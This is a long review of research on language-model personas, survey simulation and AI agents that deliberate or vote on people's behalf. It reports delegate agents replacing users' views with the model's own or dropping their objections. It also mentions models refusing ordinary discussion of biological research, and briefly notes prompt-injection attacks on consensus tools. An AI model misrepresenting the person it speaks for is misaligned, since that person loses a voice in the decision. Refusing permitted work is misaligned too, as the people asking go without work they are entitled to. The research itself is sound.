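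Value profiles describe what a person cares about. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a questionnaire in which people read 57 short descriptions of a person and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. The researchers average related items to score each of 19 values, then adjust the scores for how high the respondent's ratings are overall. Two cleaners of the same age and income can then get different personas because one puts security first and the other nature.

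*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values carried more information about how they would rate things than demographics did. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used value profiles drawn from surveys in several countries to reduce the error in simulated answers, most of all for populations that appear rarely in the training data. Value profiles are the persona type closest to a value model in the strict sense, because they describe how someone judges results.

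### Two hours with an interviewer

The most detailed personas come from real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours. It asked for their life story and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, played five economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

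The researchers put each transcript into a prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the study's well-known 85% figure means the simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The figure is easy to misread as the share of answers that matched, but that share was lower because participants often changed their own answers in that time. On the same measure, personas given only demographic facts reached about 70%.

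Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and report the plain percentages:

| Source of the predicted answer | Answers matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Persona from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Persona from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% |
| Persona from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
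| Model fine-tuned with interviews and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas, the most common and cheapest kind, did barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. That simple guess would score about 75% on the measure behind the well-known 85% figure, since 59.3 divided by 79.5 is 0.746. Interviews still add information, and the model did not just look up the answers in them, since the transcripts stated the answer to only about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten.

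For a simulator of groups, the spread of opinion matters more than each person's answer. Demographic personas had 70% of the real spread, and personas built from both interviews and survey answers had 87%. The correlation between attitudes and ideology also fell, from 0.57 to 0.38, but it was 0.26 among the real participants. The simulated public was therefore still more uniform and more partisan than the real one. The interviews brought no improvement in the economic games, so a persona that correctly predicts someone's opinion of the road charge may not predict whether she will pay it or take the bus.

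Interviews also weaken two of the arguments for simulation. Participants received $60 each, about $63,000 in all, for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. That expense is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the personas for many questions. People who avoid surveys are also unlikely to talk to a machine for two hours. Adults without a high-school degree made up 2.3% of the sample, compared with a target of 10.6%. A shorter interview might help, since removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

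Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The terms of the participants' consent don't allow the company to use their interviews.

### Training on survey answers

Builders can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, here people's answers to surveys. The largest such effort that *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reviews used 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. The two models it produced predicted the results of new experiments with 26% and 30% less error than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024.

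Jiang and Lin's team fine-tuned models on interviews and questionnaires about an actual policy, China's "common prosperity" programme for narrowing the wealth gap. The distance between simulated and real answers was 0.30 to 0.46 for these models and 1.44 for GPT-5 without such training. The gains were often larger for people with low incomes, informal jobs or little schooling. But the team first had to interview and survey people about the programme, so the models extended a consultation that had already taken place.

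Training does not replace knowledge of the individual. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demographic facts alone, it matched 62.2% of answers, compared with 75.2% when it also had the interviews and surveys. Training also does not always carry over to new topics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a specialised model that beat a demographics-based statistical model on unseen questions from familiar surveys. On entirely new questions, about 4.7% of the specialised model's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in the prompt. A council that asks about a new charge may do better with the strongest general model than with a specialised one.

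### Correcting the answers with real ones

The council can't use any of these methods to work out how wrong its 30% might be. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that good results on earlier questions can't guarantee how accurate a simulation will be on a new one. Suppose a model overestimates support among shopkeepers by five points and underestimates it among cleaners by five. If the two groups are the same size, their combined figure is exactly right, but the gap between them is off by ten points. The researchers recommend asking some real people the same question and using their answers to correct the simulation.

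Let S be the average simulated answer for the whole group, H the average answer of a small random sample of real members, and S_H the average simulated answer for those same members. Then

corrected estimate = S + (H − S_H)

For example, the model might put support among all the city's cleaners at 40%. The council asks 100 cleaners, and 28% are in favour. The model had predicted 37% for these 100, which was nine points too high, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 9 = 31%. This is higher than the 28% in the human sample because the formula adjusts for the model's prediction being three points lower for those 100 cleaners than for cleaners in general.

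The correction removes the model's bias, on average, even if the model is bad. But a bad model adds random error, which can make the result less precise than the 100 human answers alone. Statisticians therefore use the data to choose a weight between 0 and 1, and multiply both simulated figures by it. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 8 + (28 − 7.4) = 28.6%. With a weight of 0, the estimate is 28%, the figure from the human answers alone.

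*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers each. Uncorrected estimates from four simulation methods were off by 35% to 86% on average. A tuned correction reduced the error to 3% to 5%. But the best weights for the simulations averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected figure was close to the plain average of the human answers. Giving the simulations full weight made the estimates less precise than using the human sample alone.

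The gain in precision was at most 14%, equivalent to asking 114 people instead of 100. For the cleaners, this would narrow the margin of error from about 9.0 to 8.4 percentage points. Hullman and colleagues report a similar gain from a much larger study, in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues used small models, and stronger ones should add more, but the gain from any model is limited because people change their answers. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, concludes that simulated subjects "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones.

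A correction for the whole population can also make one group's figures worse. In the diet survey it reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups that Krsteski and colleagues checked, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A pluralistic simulator would need a human sample from each group, and the cost grows with the number of groups. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any answers.

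Correction is hardest in the cases where simulation seems most useful. It requires real members of the group to answer the same question as the personas, so it can't help with people who refuse every survey, and correcting all 18 versions of the road charge would take human answers on each of them. Hullman and colleagues describe a procedure for exploratory work that needs fewer human answers, in which researchers simulate every version and then put only the most promising ones to people. However, researchers may discard good versions this way. If the personas wrongly dismiss the exemption for night workers, the council won't ask the cleaners about it unless it also adds a few randomly chosen rejected versions to its survey.

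## The view that simulation should map disagreement, not predict opinion

A council that wants to know what share of its cleaners supports the road charge has to ask some of them. Some researchers think simulation is better suited to other questions, such as whom the charge would affect, what each side would argue, and where the sides would still disagree after hearing one another. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues at the United Nations University's institute in Macau, AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria designed KITA AI for this purpose, based on needs that people at the UN had described.

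The best reason for this view is that officials can check an argument without knowing how many people would make it. If a simulated cleaner objects that no bus runs at four in the morning, the council can check the timetable. A map of arguments can also show whether hauliers and residents disagree about the traffic, which a better study might settle, or about who should pay, which calls for negotiation or a vote.

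But mapping disagreement still involves prediction. Listing an argument under "cleaners" is a prediction that cleaners would make it, and a finding that two groups can't agree is also a prediction about them. Omissions are also hard to notice, because an official can check the arguments in a report but not the ones that no agent produced.

### How KITA AI works

KITA AI has three main modules, which add in turn to a shared transcript. The agent builder creates the personas and gives each a demographic identity and a system of values. For the road charge, one might be a night cleaner in her forties who cares most about fairness to low-paid workers. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want the personas to include at least the prominent conflicting voices.

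In the debate engine, agents put their proposals in a form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in 1958. This form separates a claim from the facts behind it and from the "warrant", the principle that connects the two. The cleaner might claim that night workers should be exempt because no bus runs when they travel. Her warrant is that people should pay only if they have an alternative. A critic can dispute the fact, which is part of the effect model, or the principle, which is part of the value model.

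Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and if nobody answers it, the engine treats it as conceded. The result is an argument graph, a diagram in which each argument is a point and each objection is an arrow to its target. KITA AI draws here on the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who showed in 1995 how to work out from the arrows alone which arguments survive. In the simplest version, an argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if a surviving argument defeats each of its attackers. Take these three:

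- A: The charge should apply at all hours.
- B: Night workers should not pay, because they have no bus. (B attacks A.)
- C: A night bus will start before the charge does. (C attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so it survives and defeats B. A then has no attacker left, so it survives too. Without C, B would defeat A.

If C is instead "Residents' sleep matters more than the cost to night workers", the cleaner's agent rejects it for the same reason that it made argument B, so B and C attack each other. It is consistent to accept either A and C together or B alone, and nothing in the graph favours either position. KITA AI reports this non-convergence as a result, with each side's reasons.

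The outcome depends on what the agents know. Because silence counts as a concession, a group can lose an argument that its real members would have won. Suppose the new night bus will not stop on the eastern edge of the city, where many cleaners live. If no agent knows this, no agent answers C, and the cleaners' case fails.

The report engines then assess the proposals separately under several value systems. This gives some protection against agreement reached too easily, because a proposal that every agent accepts can still do badly under one of them. Two optional modules can search the web for background or connect an outside model of the policy's effects.

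KITA AI also has two modes for testing it on past decisions. In a backtest, the system searches only for web pages published before a real policy debate ended and tries to reproduce the outcome. But the language model may have learned the outcome during training, so the altered-scenario mode changes the original facts and checks whether the proposals change to suit them. For example, if the real city had no night buses, the altered one might have plenty. A system that still proposed an exemption for night workers would probably be repeating what it learned in training.

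Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have published no accuracy results for either mode, although users can browse a set of finished runs. A successful backtest would show that the system can identify the winning proposal, but that is limited support for a tool meant to map disagreement, which must also include the arguments of those who lost. An altered scenario has no historical record to compare against, so the test can show that the system responds to new facts but not that it responds as people would.

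### Agreement that comes from the model

Artificial consensus is agreement among simulated participants that comes from the model or the procedure rather than from the views they were given. It is particularly harmful in a tool for mapping disagreement, because the user may take it for good news.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-3.5 in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, the agents rated how serious a problem the topic was, from 0 to 10. A third participant was told only "You are an American", so its ratings showed the model's own leaning.

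This third agent hardly moved, while the partisans drifted towards it. On every topic except immigration, the model leaned towards the Democratic view and the Republican agents shifted the most. The drift also happened when the researchers removed the third agent, and even when Republicans talked only to other Republicans. Real people, by contrast, tend to become more polarised after discussing policy with their own side, as Labour and Conservative supporters did in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

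The researchers then trained another model, Mistral 7B, on answers from a Republican persona. The same characters drifted towards the Republican leaning. Since the characters had not changed, this is strong evidence that the model determined where the debates ended.

These models date from 2023, but newer studies still find the problem. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that the opinion agents settle on depends strongly on the topic and the model's biases, and very little on their starting opinions. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents opposing positions on moral dilemmas and news topics. After three rounds, the majority agreed in 59% to 76% of cases with the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The share varied with the model and with which agents could hear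 each other. On yes-or-no questions, chance agreement would be about 50%, so the model's own opinion has a clear influence but does not settle every debate.

Wan and colleagues also tracked the facts that mattered most to each issue. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news, 68% of these facts disappeared from their statements after three rounds. In a control run where agents kept writing but never saw each other's statements, only 19% disappeared, so most of the loss came from the exchange. In a debate on the road charge, agents might stop mentioning the missing night bus and express only a general wish to balance access with clean air.

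Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions distinct but preserved few of the facts. A simulator can therefore show disagreement after losing the reasons for it. KITA AI's graph should help, because it keeps early arguments on record even if the agents stop mentioning them.

### Seven models instead of one

If one model pulls all its personas towards its own opinion, a builder could use several models. The AI Council described earlier, in which three agents debate and a separate panel judges the options, was built to test this. *Preserving Disagreement* reports 120 deliberations, 60 on child welfare and 60 on housing. Each panel had seven evaluators, three who put security first and one each who prioritised risk-taking, practicality, performance and simplicity. For each topic, one small model played every part in 25 deliberations, and each evaluator had a different small model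 in the other 35.

The main measure is first-choice concentration, which shows how far the votes cluster on one option. If the most popular of the three options gets m of the seven votes, then

concentration = (m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

Unanimity gives 100%, and the most even split possible, 3–2–2, gives 14.3%. (The formula printed in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, which would make this 20%, but the paper's own list of values matches the unrounded version.)

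| Topic | One model | Seven models | Seven models, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

With seven models instead of one, average support for the most popular child welfare option fell from 5.6 of seven votes to 4.5, and for the most popular housing option from 4.5 to 3.4. The effect is large, but it rarely changed the winner on child welfare. Intensive support for families, with small caseloads and frequent home visits, won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of the 35 with seven. Much of this agreement may have been reasonable, because the alternatives were taking children into care and the standard service with large caseloads. On housing, public construction won 23 of 25 runs with one model. With seven models, it won 12 of 35, rent control won 15, deregulation won three, and five were ties.

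The last column of the table shows a second intervention. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning without seeing its vote and scored from 0 to 1 how well the reasoning followed from the assigned value. The evaluator's points were then multiplied by this score, so an evaluator with a score of 0.6 would give its first choice 1.2 points instead of the usual two, and its second choice 0.6 instead of one.

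On child welfare, this weighting made the results less concentrated, as several evaluators who sided with the majority had low scores. On housing, it made them more concentrated. The evaluators for performance and risk-taking scored highest, at 0.95 and 0.86, and both usually chose deregulation, while those with low scores were spread over the other two options. The weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. A council that used it would give more say to the values that the available models happen to express well. *Preserving Disagreement* sensibly recommends publishing both versions.

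### Different values or different models?

The evaluators were assigned the same values whether they ran on one model or on seven, so the extra variety came from the models. That variety might still be useful if different models express the assigned values more faithfully, but it might only reflect each model's own tendencies.

The evaluators' habits seem to matter a good deal. The three evaluators for security had identical values, yet on child welfare one consistently voted for established methods while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Low concentration doesn't show that evaluators represent their values faithfully either. Seven evaluators picking among three options at random would have an average concentration of about 29%, more than the 22.9% on housing. The real votes were much steadier than random ones (the practical evaluator chose public housing in 91% of runs),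 but a model with a fixed preference would be just as steady.

The way the models got their roles makes the two explanations harder to separate. The model that used words such as "safety" and "stability" most was a natural candidate for the security role, so a model's habits often matched its assigned value. The debating agents also ran on different models in the two conditions, so the evaluators read different debates.

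A better experiment would give every value to every model, to separate the value's effect on the vote from the model's. If security led to rent control on all seven models, for example, the value would explain the vote. *Preserving Disagreement* leaves this experiment for future work. It estimates that both sides reasoned from their assigned values in only about half of the pairings where two values should conflict (55% on child welfare and 45% on housing). These results come from small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and stronger models may keep to their roles better.

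Different votes also don't guarantee different arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by models from five companies on 195 questions from a *New York Times* debate series. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the neurotic pursuit of sterility.

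Variety improved when the researchers asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A single model then produced about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five together produced 74%. Together they produced nearly all the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that a single writer had made. This gives a council a good first list, but the missing arguments are the narrow, personal ones that officials are also least likely to think of themselves.

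### Arranging the discussion, or joining it

Two other tools let users decide how simulated people interact. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library of the same name, with agents, structures that determine who sees whose answers, and moderators that summarise the result. The library can draw its personas from a large American election survey. Users can set up a two-sided debate, a chain in which each agent builds on the last, or a network that gives one group's comments to everyone else. They can also keep the agents apart so that they don't pull one another towards agreement, but the agents can still share the model's bias.

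In three experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues used simulated focus groups to write proposals for a particular audience, then showed them to real members of that audience. In 88% of trials, conservatives preferred the focus group's ideas for a solar panel company to those of a model working alone. Liberals preferred the focus group's ideas in 69% of trials for charter schools and 66% for homeless shelters. This is good evidence that the method produces appealing text, but it doesn't show that the simulated groups argued as the real ones would, because a shelter proposal can appeal to liberals without answering the objections liberal neighbours would raise.

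HoPeS (Human-Oriented Perspective Shifting) lets the user take over a stakeholder's role. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which AI agents representing farmers, environmentalists and government bodies argue over a simulated landscape. One user watched a run and then played the researcher who advises the others. In the last phase, the user recommended spending 70% of the budget on agriculture. The environmental group objected, and the government agent settled on 45%.

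The user felt frustrated and wanted to try again, presenting the evidence differently. A planner who played the cleaner might likewise learn how it feels to have a sound objection dismissed, which they couldn't learn from a list of arguments. But the demonstration had only one user and no comparison group, so it can't show whether such lessons are realistic. Although the user found the agents plausible, a planner who has never met a night cleaner may also find a stereotype plausible.

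### Would the real groups make these arguments?

The main weakness of this approach is that no accepted test exists for whether simulated groups make the arguments the real groups would make. Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no established framework for judging how well a language model plays a particular role. Without one, a builder can show that a simulated debate is orderly and varied, but not that it represents the groups accurately.

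The closest thing to such a test appeared in November 2026. US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations and consider public comments, which leaves a record of what companies, unions, campaigners and individuals argued. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked language models how 558 sets of proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with the comments people had filed. Depending on the model and method, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one in the comments.

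For mapping disagreement, the share of human points that a model reproduces matters more, because an official can discard bad arguments but can't consider ones the model left out. GPT-5 reproduced 38% of the human points without personas and 60% when it answered as seven kinds of stakeholder. Most of this gain came from writing far more. About four in five of its points still matched nothing anyone had filed. An official would therefore have a lot to read, and 40% of the human points would still be missing.

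The personas changed the positions that models took more than the arguments they made. Safety was the most common concern in trade unions' comments, but it was the subject of only 6% of the models' points. Most of the models agreed least with the unions, even when the researchers told them to write as a union. The models also toned down the conflict, opposing a proposal outright in 5% of their points, compared with about 30% of human points. A council that relied on such a map would expect requests for amendments and might be surprised by a campaign to scrap the charge.

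These results are a limited test. Members of the group may still recognise an argument that nobody filed, and people who comment on federal rules are better organised than most. A night cleaner without a union may be missing from both the comments and the simulation. Spangher and colleagues also tested no model newer than GPT-5, which came out in 2025.

They found that letting GPT-5 draw on evidence people had cited in comments on other rules helped it more than personas did. The share of its points that matched a human one rose from 18% to 25%. They conclude that the models lack information about the groups, and that instructions to speak for a group can't supply it. For the road charge, a council should therefore give the agents letters from unions, complaints to the bus company and minutes of residents' meetings before the debate begins.

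## The view that agents should speak for people who brief them

An agent would learn about cleaners in general from union letters and minutes. The council could also let each cleaner brief a delegate agent, which speaks for one particular person. The agent would interview her about the road charge for a few minutes, join a discussion with the agents of shopkeepers, hauliers and residents, and then show her what it had said in her name.

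A delegate agent works from what a particular night cleaner told it, perhaps that she supports the charge because her son has asthma, while even a persona with a life story starts from what a language model associates with night cleaners. The cleaner can also read the transcript and correct her agent if it demands an exemption she never wanted. Nobody can do this for a persona, because the person it describes doesn't exist.

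Interviewing people makes delegation slower than silicon sampling, but an interview takes far less of their time than six weekends in a citizens' assembly. However, a cleaner who never does the interview has no agent to speak for her in the discussion.

### From digital twins to digital representatives

In *Augmented Democracy*, a Q&A about his 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo proposes that every citizen could have a "digital twin", software that predicts how they would vote on each bill before parliament. He argues that direct democracy is held back by a lack of time and attention, not a lack of ways to vote. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend about €30 million, yet only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A twin would learn from questionnaires, its user's corrections and, with permission, the user's reading and shopping habits. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial experiments,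 partly because he thought the technology wasn't ready.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tried the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The data came from 267 online volunteers, who made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also mostly did better than assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. All six were more accurate for liberals and for college graduates than for others. When the two proposals switched order, some models made the same choice less than 70% of the time.

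In that test the models were given only a volunteer's demographic details and politics, so the test was closer to silicon sampling than to delegation. When a model was also given some of the volunteers' own choices, it reproduced the preferences of the whole group better, which supports the case for briefing. Gudiño and colleagues still judged the models unready for real use. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), an agent has to represent a citizen's preferences well enough before it can extend her participation.

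Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge whether an agent represents someone well enough by the group's decision. The agent can say something different from what the person would have said, as long as the participants can expect an outcome as good for them as if the person had taken part. Suppose the cleaner would have asked for no charge before six in the morning, and her agent asks for an exemption for early shifts. If the group adopts the same plan either way, she is no worse off.

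To test this, the researchers used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in small groups. Each person had written an opinion and then a critique of a statement drafted by an AI mediator. The researchers replaced only the critiques, using text from models fine-tuned on other people's critiques. Even when they replaced every critique in a group, the predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. However, the predictions came from another model, not from the participants.

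The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques, which exposes a weakness in judging agents by outcomes. If a lone objection doesn't affect the outcome, an agent can omit its person's objection and still count as a good representative. In one example, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed with the draft. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations that help design better procedures, and don't advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

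### The Habermas Machine

The mediator in those records came from Google DeepMind's work on the Habermas Machine, which helps people find common ground but leaves them to write and vote for themselves. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), each participant writes a short opinion, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The machine combines these predictions by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts by how many people are predicted to prefer each one. A draft that beats all the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the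 winner, and the machine repeats the process with their critiques.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. A model can therefore infer something useful about how a person would vote from a paragraph of their opinion. But in these experiments the person was still there to reject a bad prediction. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation.

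### Deliberating while the user is away

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate without their users. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which the file seems to contain enough information. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method then picks the winner from the agents' rankings. Users can edit everything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them their agent's action that is most likely to misrepresent them.

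The results weaken both arguments for delegation. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 (identical texts would score 1). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view replaced the user's, which would be a form of artificial consensus. The comparison is small, with only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users may sometimes really agree. Still, it suggests that a cleaner should brief her agent on the road charge itself rather than rely on what she once told it about her life.

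Users also rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight ever revised one. Some of the others may have been content, but being able to correct an agent protects only people who read what it wrote. Correcting an agent's memory also leaves its earlier opinions unchanged, so the more an agent has done, the more mistakes its user has to find by hand.

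The site's winning statements were vague. Two AI judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how concretely they described what should happen. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges found them less representative of the agents' opinions. People can reject a statement over a detail such as a price or a starting time.

### Agents that divide a budget

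Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran a much larger test. Each agent interviews the person it represents, asking an opening question and two follow-ups. Five agents then hold a discussion, each sending one message per round so that none dominates by talking more often. After each round, another AI agent, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises the policy. The agents representing people are instructed not to invent views for them or accept a proposal on their behalf, though they may say what they think the person would accept.

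The rule-writing task described earlier, in which invented citizens accepted almost anything, was about how swarms of AI agents should behave. All 1,000 discussions ended after five of a possible 20 rounds. The citizens found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group that had never heard from them. Almost every group adopted many of the same rules. For example, 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kind of action. So a satisfied persona is weak evidence that its agent achieved anything.

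In the budget task that replaced it, for example, agents discussing AI and privacy had to divide the money among consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, reduced data collection, and people's ownership of their data. The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the persona had wanted. If the persona gives priority i a share of aᵢ and the group gives it bᵢ, then

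similarity = 100 − ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|)

Suppose a persona wants to split the budget 40/30/20/10 across four priorities and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, and subtracting it from 100 gives a similarity of 80. The formula halves the sum because moving one point of the budget changes two priorities, one up and one down. The similarity is the percentage of the money that both budgets spend on the same priorities.

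A high score doesn't by itself show influence. This persona would score 80 even if her agent had said nothing and the group had divided the money equally. A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations among agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models, provides a comparison. On average, the final budget of a persona's own group scored 75.0 for similarity to what the persona wanted, while the budgets of other groups on the same topic scored 68.8. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised the score by about six points.

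### What gives an agent influence

In both experiments, the researchers randomly varied how each agent argued, when it spoke and which model it ran on. In the main one, the agents used models from five developers. Those running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with no significant differences among the other three. Agents also did better if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later in the round or asked for specific percentages. It made no difference whether they argued with emotional appeals or with step-by-step logic. The Gemini experiment confirmed the pattern and gives an idea of the sizes:

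| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages 10 words longer | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a 10-step scale | +0.34 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | +0.44 |
| Asking for the persona's preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | +2.12 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These effects look small, but so is the total benefit of having an agent. The researchers varied message length from about five to 100 words. At 0.36 points for every 10 words, the longest messages would gain about 3.4 points over the shortest, more than half of that benefit.

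Exaggerating didn't help the agents. An exaggerating agent might demand 100% for a priority when its persona wanted 60% and the draft gave it 40%. In the main experiment, agents that asked for what their personas wanted did better than those that exaggerated, and in the Gemini experiment the two did about equally well.

Some of this extra influence may be fair, since a person with detailed and strong views has reason to want a forceful agent. But a hauliers' association would soon learn which instructions work, giving it an advantage over a cleaner briefing an agent for the first time. If everyone used those instructions, the advantage would largely disappear, but discussions would be longer and less friendly. The council could prevent much of this by giving all agents the same model and word limit and by varying the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a related remedy, which is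 to give each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point in the discussion.

Participants could also attack the software directly by submitting text that the AI treats as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British deliberation experiment to simulate such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, and tested ways to detect and resist them.

### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans to try three ways of making a budget, in random order and each on a different topic. In direct discussion, the participant typed messages to four AI agents playing invented people. With an agent representative, the participant gave an interview and the agent spoke in their place. In the third method, a single AI called the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. The study had 746 participants after excluding people who failed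 an attention check.

Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10, averaging 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in procedural justice. Procedural justice covers whether people thought the process was consistent, unbiased, accurate and ethical, and gave them influence. The remaining gap in procedural justice was too small to distinguish from zero.

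The 68% depends on the choice of measure. It matches the questionnaire that people filled in after each process, where agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. On the 1-to-10 scale, agents gained 0.8 points over the single AI and direct discussion gained 1.5, so the share was 53%. On the ratings that people gave during the process, it was about 40%. People liked the agents better than the single AI on every measure, but it is less certain that agents achieved most of the gain from direct participation.

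People who took part directly were also the only human among bots, and one complained that it was hard to keep up with them. The experiment therefore can't show how delegation compares with a discussion among people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine such a discussion, they were evenly split between preferring it and preferring an agent representative.

Participants' satisfaction also doesn't show that their agents were accurate, because a person can be pleased with an agent that argues fluently but concedes the point she cared about most. Participants generally thought that their agent had represented them well, but nobody compared its messages with what they would have said in the same discussion. Each process had a different topic, so the researchers also couldn't compare the budget an agent obtained with the one the participant would have obtained on the same question.

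People's ratings of their agent's accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion, so more accurate agents may not remove that preference. Some participants wrote that they had felt no agency, and one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, compared with taking part directly. Uncooperative agents also had more influence in the experiments without people, so a company selling delegate agents would have two reasons to make them uncooperative.

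### Absent when minds might change

The most serious objection to delegation is that the person isn't there when someone makes a good argument. Suppose a resident mentions a new night bus. The cleaner might drop her demand for an exemption or ask where the bus will stop, but her agent has to guess what she would do. An agent that keeps to its brief can't respond to new facts, while one that adapts may concede something she would have defended. Anthis and colleagues let their agents adapt the position they argued for but not claim that the person had changed her mind. This is honest, but it lets the group reach an agreement that no human has accepted.

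*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that most AI tools for democracy infer preferences and are not meant to change them. It also points to a possible reply, which is that software can encourage what the political theorist Robert Goodin called "deliberation within", the reflection that each person does alone. An interviewer who asks the cleaner why she wants an exemption may help her work out her view, but she won't learn from the interview what the shopkeeper would answer.

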